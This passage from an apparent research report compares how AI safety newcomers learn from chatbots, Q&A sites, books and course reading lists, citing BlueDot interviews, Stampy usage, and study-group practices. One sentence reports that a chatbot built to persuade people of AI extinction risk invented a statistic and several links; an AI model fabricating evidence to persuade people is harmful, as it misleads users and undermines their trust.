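There is no good count of newcomers who use chatbots or question-and-answer sites instead of books and reading lists. The limited evidence mostly shows people using chatbots alongside their reading.

Most of the participants BlueDot interviewed in 2024 had asked a chatbot to explain difficult papers. Some got wrong answers, especially if they hadn't uploaded the paper, and discovered the mistake only at the group meeting. The chatbots they used ran on much weaker models than today's. A chatbot replaces part of the reading list only when a participant reads its summary instead of the paper.

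In *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, Abungu, an organiser of a 2025 seminar on AI governance, tells participants to read for themselves before asking AI for a summary, though they may ask it to explain terms. The advice suggests that participants were tempted to skip the reading, but it doesn't show how many did.

AISafety.info answers common questions in short articles. Its team reported on Manifund that 15,000 people had visited the site in 30 days in 2023. The team has also launched a chatbot for newcomers and researchers that draws on alignment research and cites its sources.

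Most visits to the Stampy chatbot seem to have been brief. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* reviews every available recording of people using it from early June to the beginning of August 2024. Many visitors scrolled around and left. Some chose a suggested question and appeared to read the answer, but fewer went on to another. Much of the early use was by the site's own developers, and only a handful of outsiders typed sincere questions of their own, including a game programmer in Cape Town who was thinking of moving into AI safety. Using the site this way gives people a quick answer but doesn't replace a twenty-hour textbook or an eight-week course.

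The site's future is also uncertain. In an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the team described itself as a skeleton crew and had raised $395 of the $40,000 it wanted. Low donations don't show that few people read the site, but such a small team will find it hard to keep the answers current.

A different chatbot tries to persuade people that AI could kill everyone. Mikhail Samin, who organised the Russian book giveaway, described the chatbot in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025). Users can rate how helpful a reply was, from "not at all" to having completely changed their mind. The first 24 ratings averaged 4.46 out of 10. One of the zeros came from somebody who already agreed with the chatbot, and Samin worried that people who leave ratings may not be typical. A critic found that the chatbot had invented a statistic and several links. The chatbot may have changed a few minds,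 but nobody tested whether a book chapter would have changed more.

There is better evidence on how people learn about politics. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people in a randomised trial researched British political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and both groups' knowledge rose by the same amount. A newcomer could probably learn facts about AI safety from a chatbot equally well. The result may not apply to following a long argument over several weeks, and the trial didn't compare chatbots with set readings.

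### Competition, complement or bypass

Books and reading lists compete when people have a fixed number of hours. The best evidence comes from the students who could use either BlueDot's list or a single text and chose the text. UBC's course is further evidence, because it used the Atlas where many other groups use BlueDot's readings. But textbooks haven't displaced the standard list. In autumn 2025, the Toronto student group TAISI ran a fellowship on what it called almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum, including the robustness session that BlueDot had added the year before.

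The Lens Academy group best fits the view that books complement shorter reading, because its members exchanged posts and papers while reading a book together. In a survey of 61 people connected with the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, many planned more reading after it ended, which could include a book. But few people on BlueDot's courses read even the optional items on the reading list. Lens suspects that barely anyone who reads *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* looks up the extra material on its website, which was written to go with the book. People seem to combine the formats when a course or a group gives them a reason to, and much less often on their own.

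The idea that newcomers bypass books fits the Toronto fellowship and the many people who have taken BlueDot's courses without needing to open a whole book. It doesn't fit the people who told AI Safety Quest that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had made them interested in the field. They could have moved on to a reading list and skipped the textbooks, so a comparison of course materials wouldn't show that they had started with a popular book.
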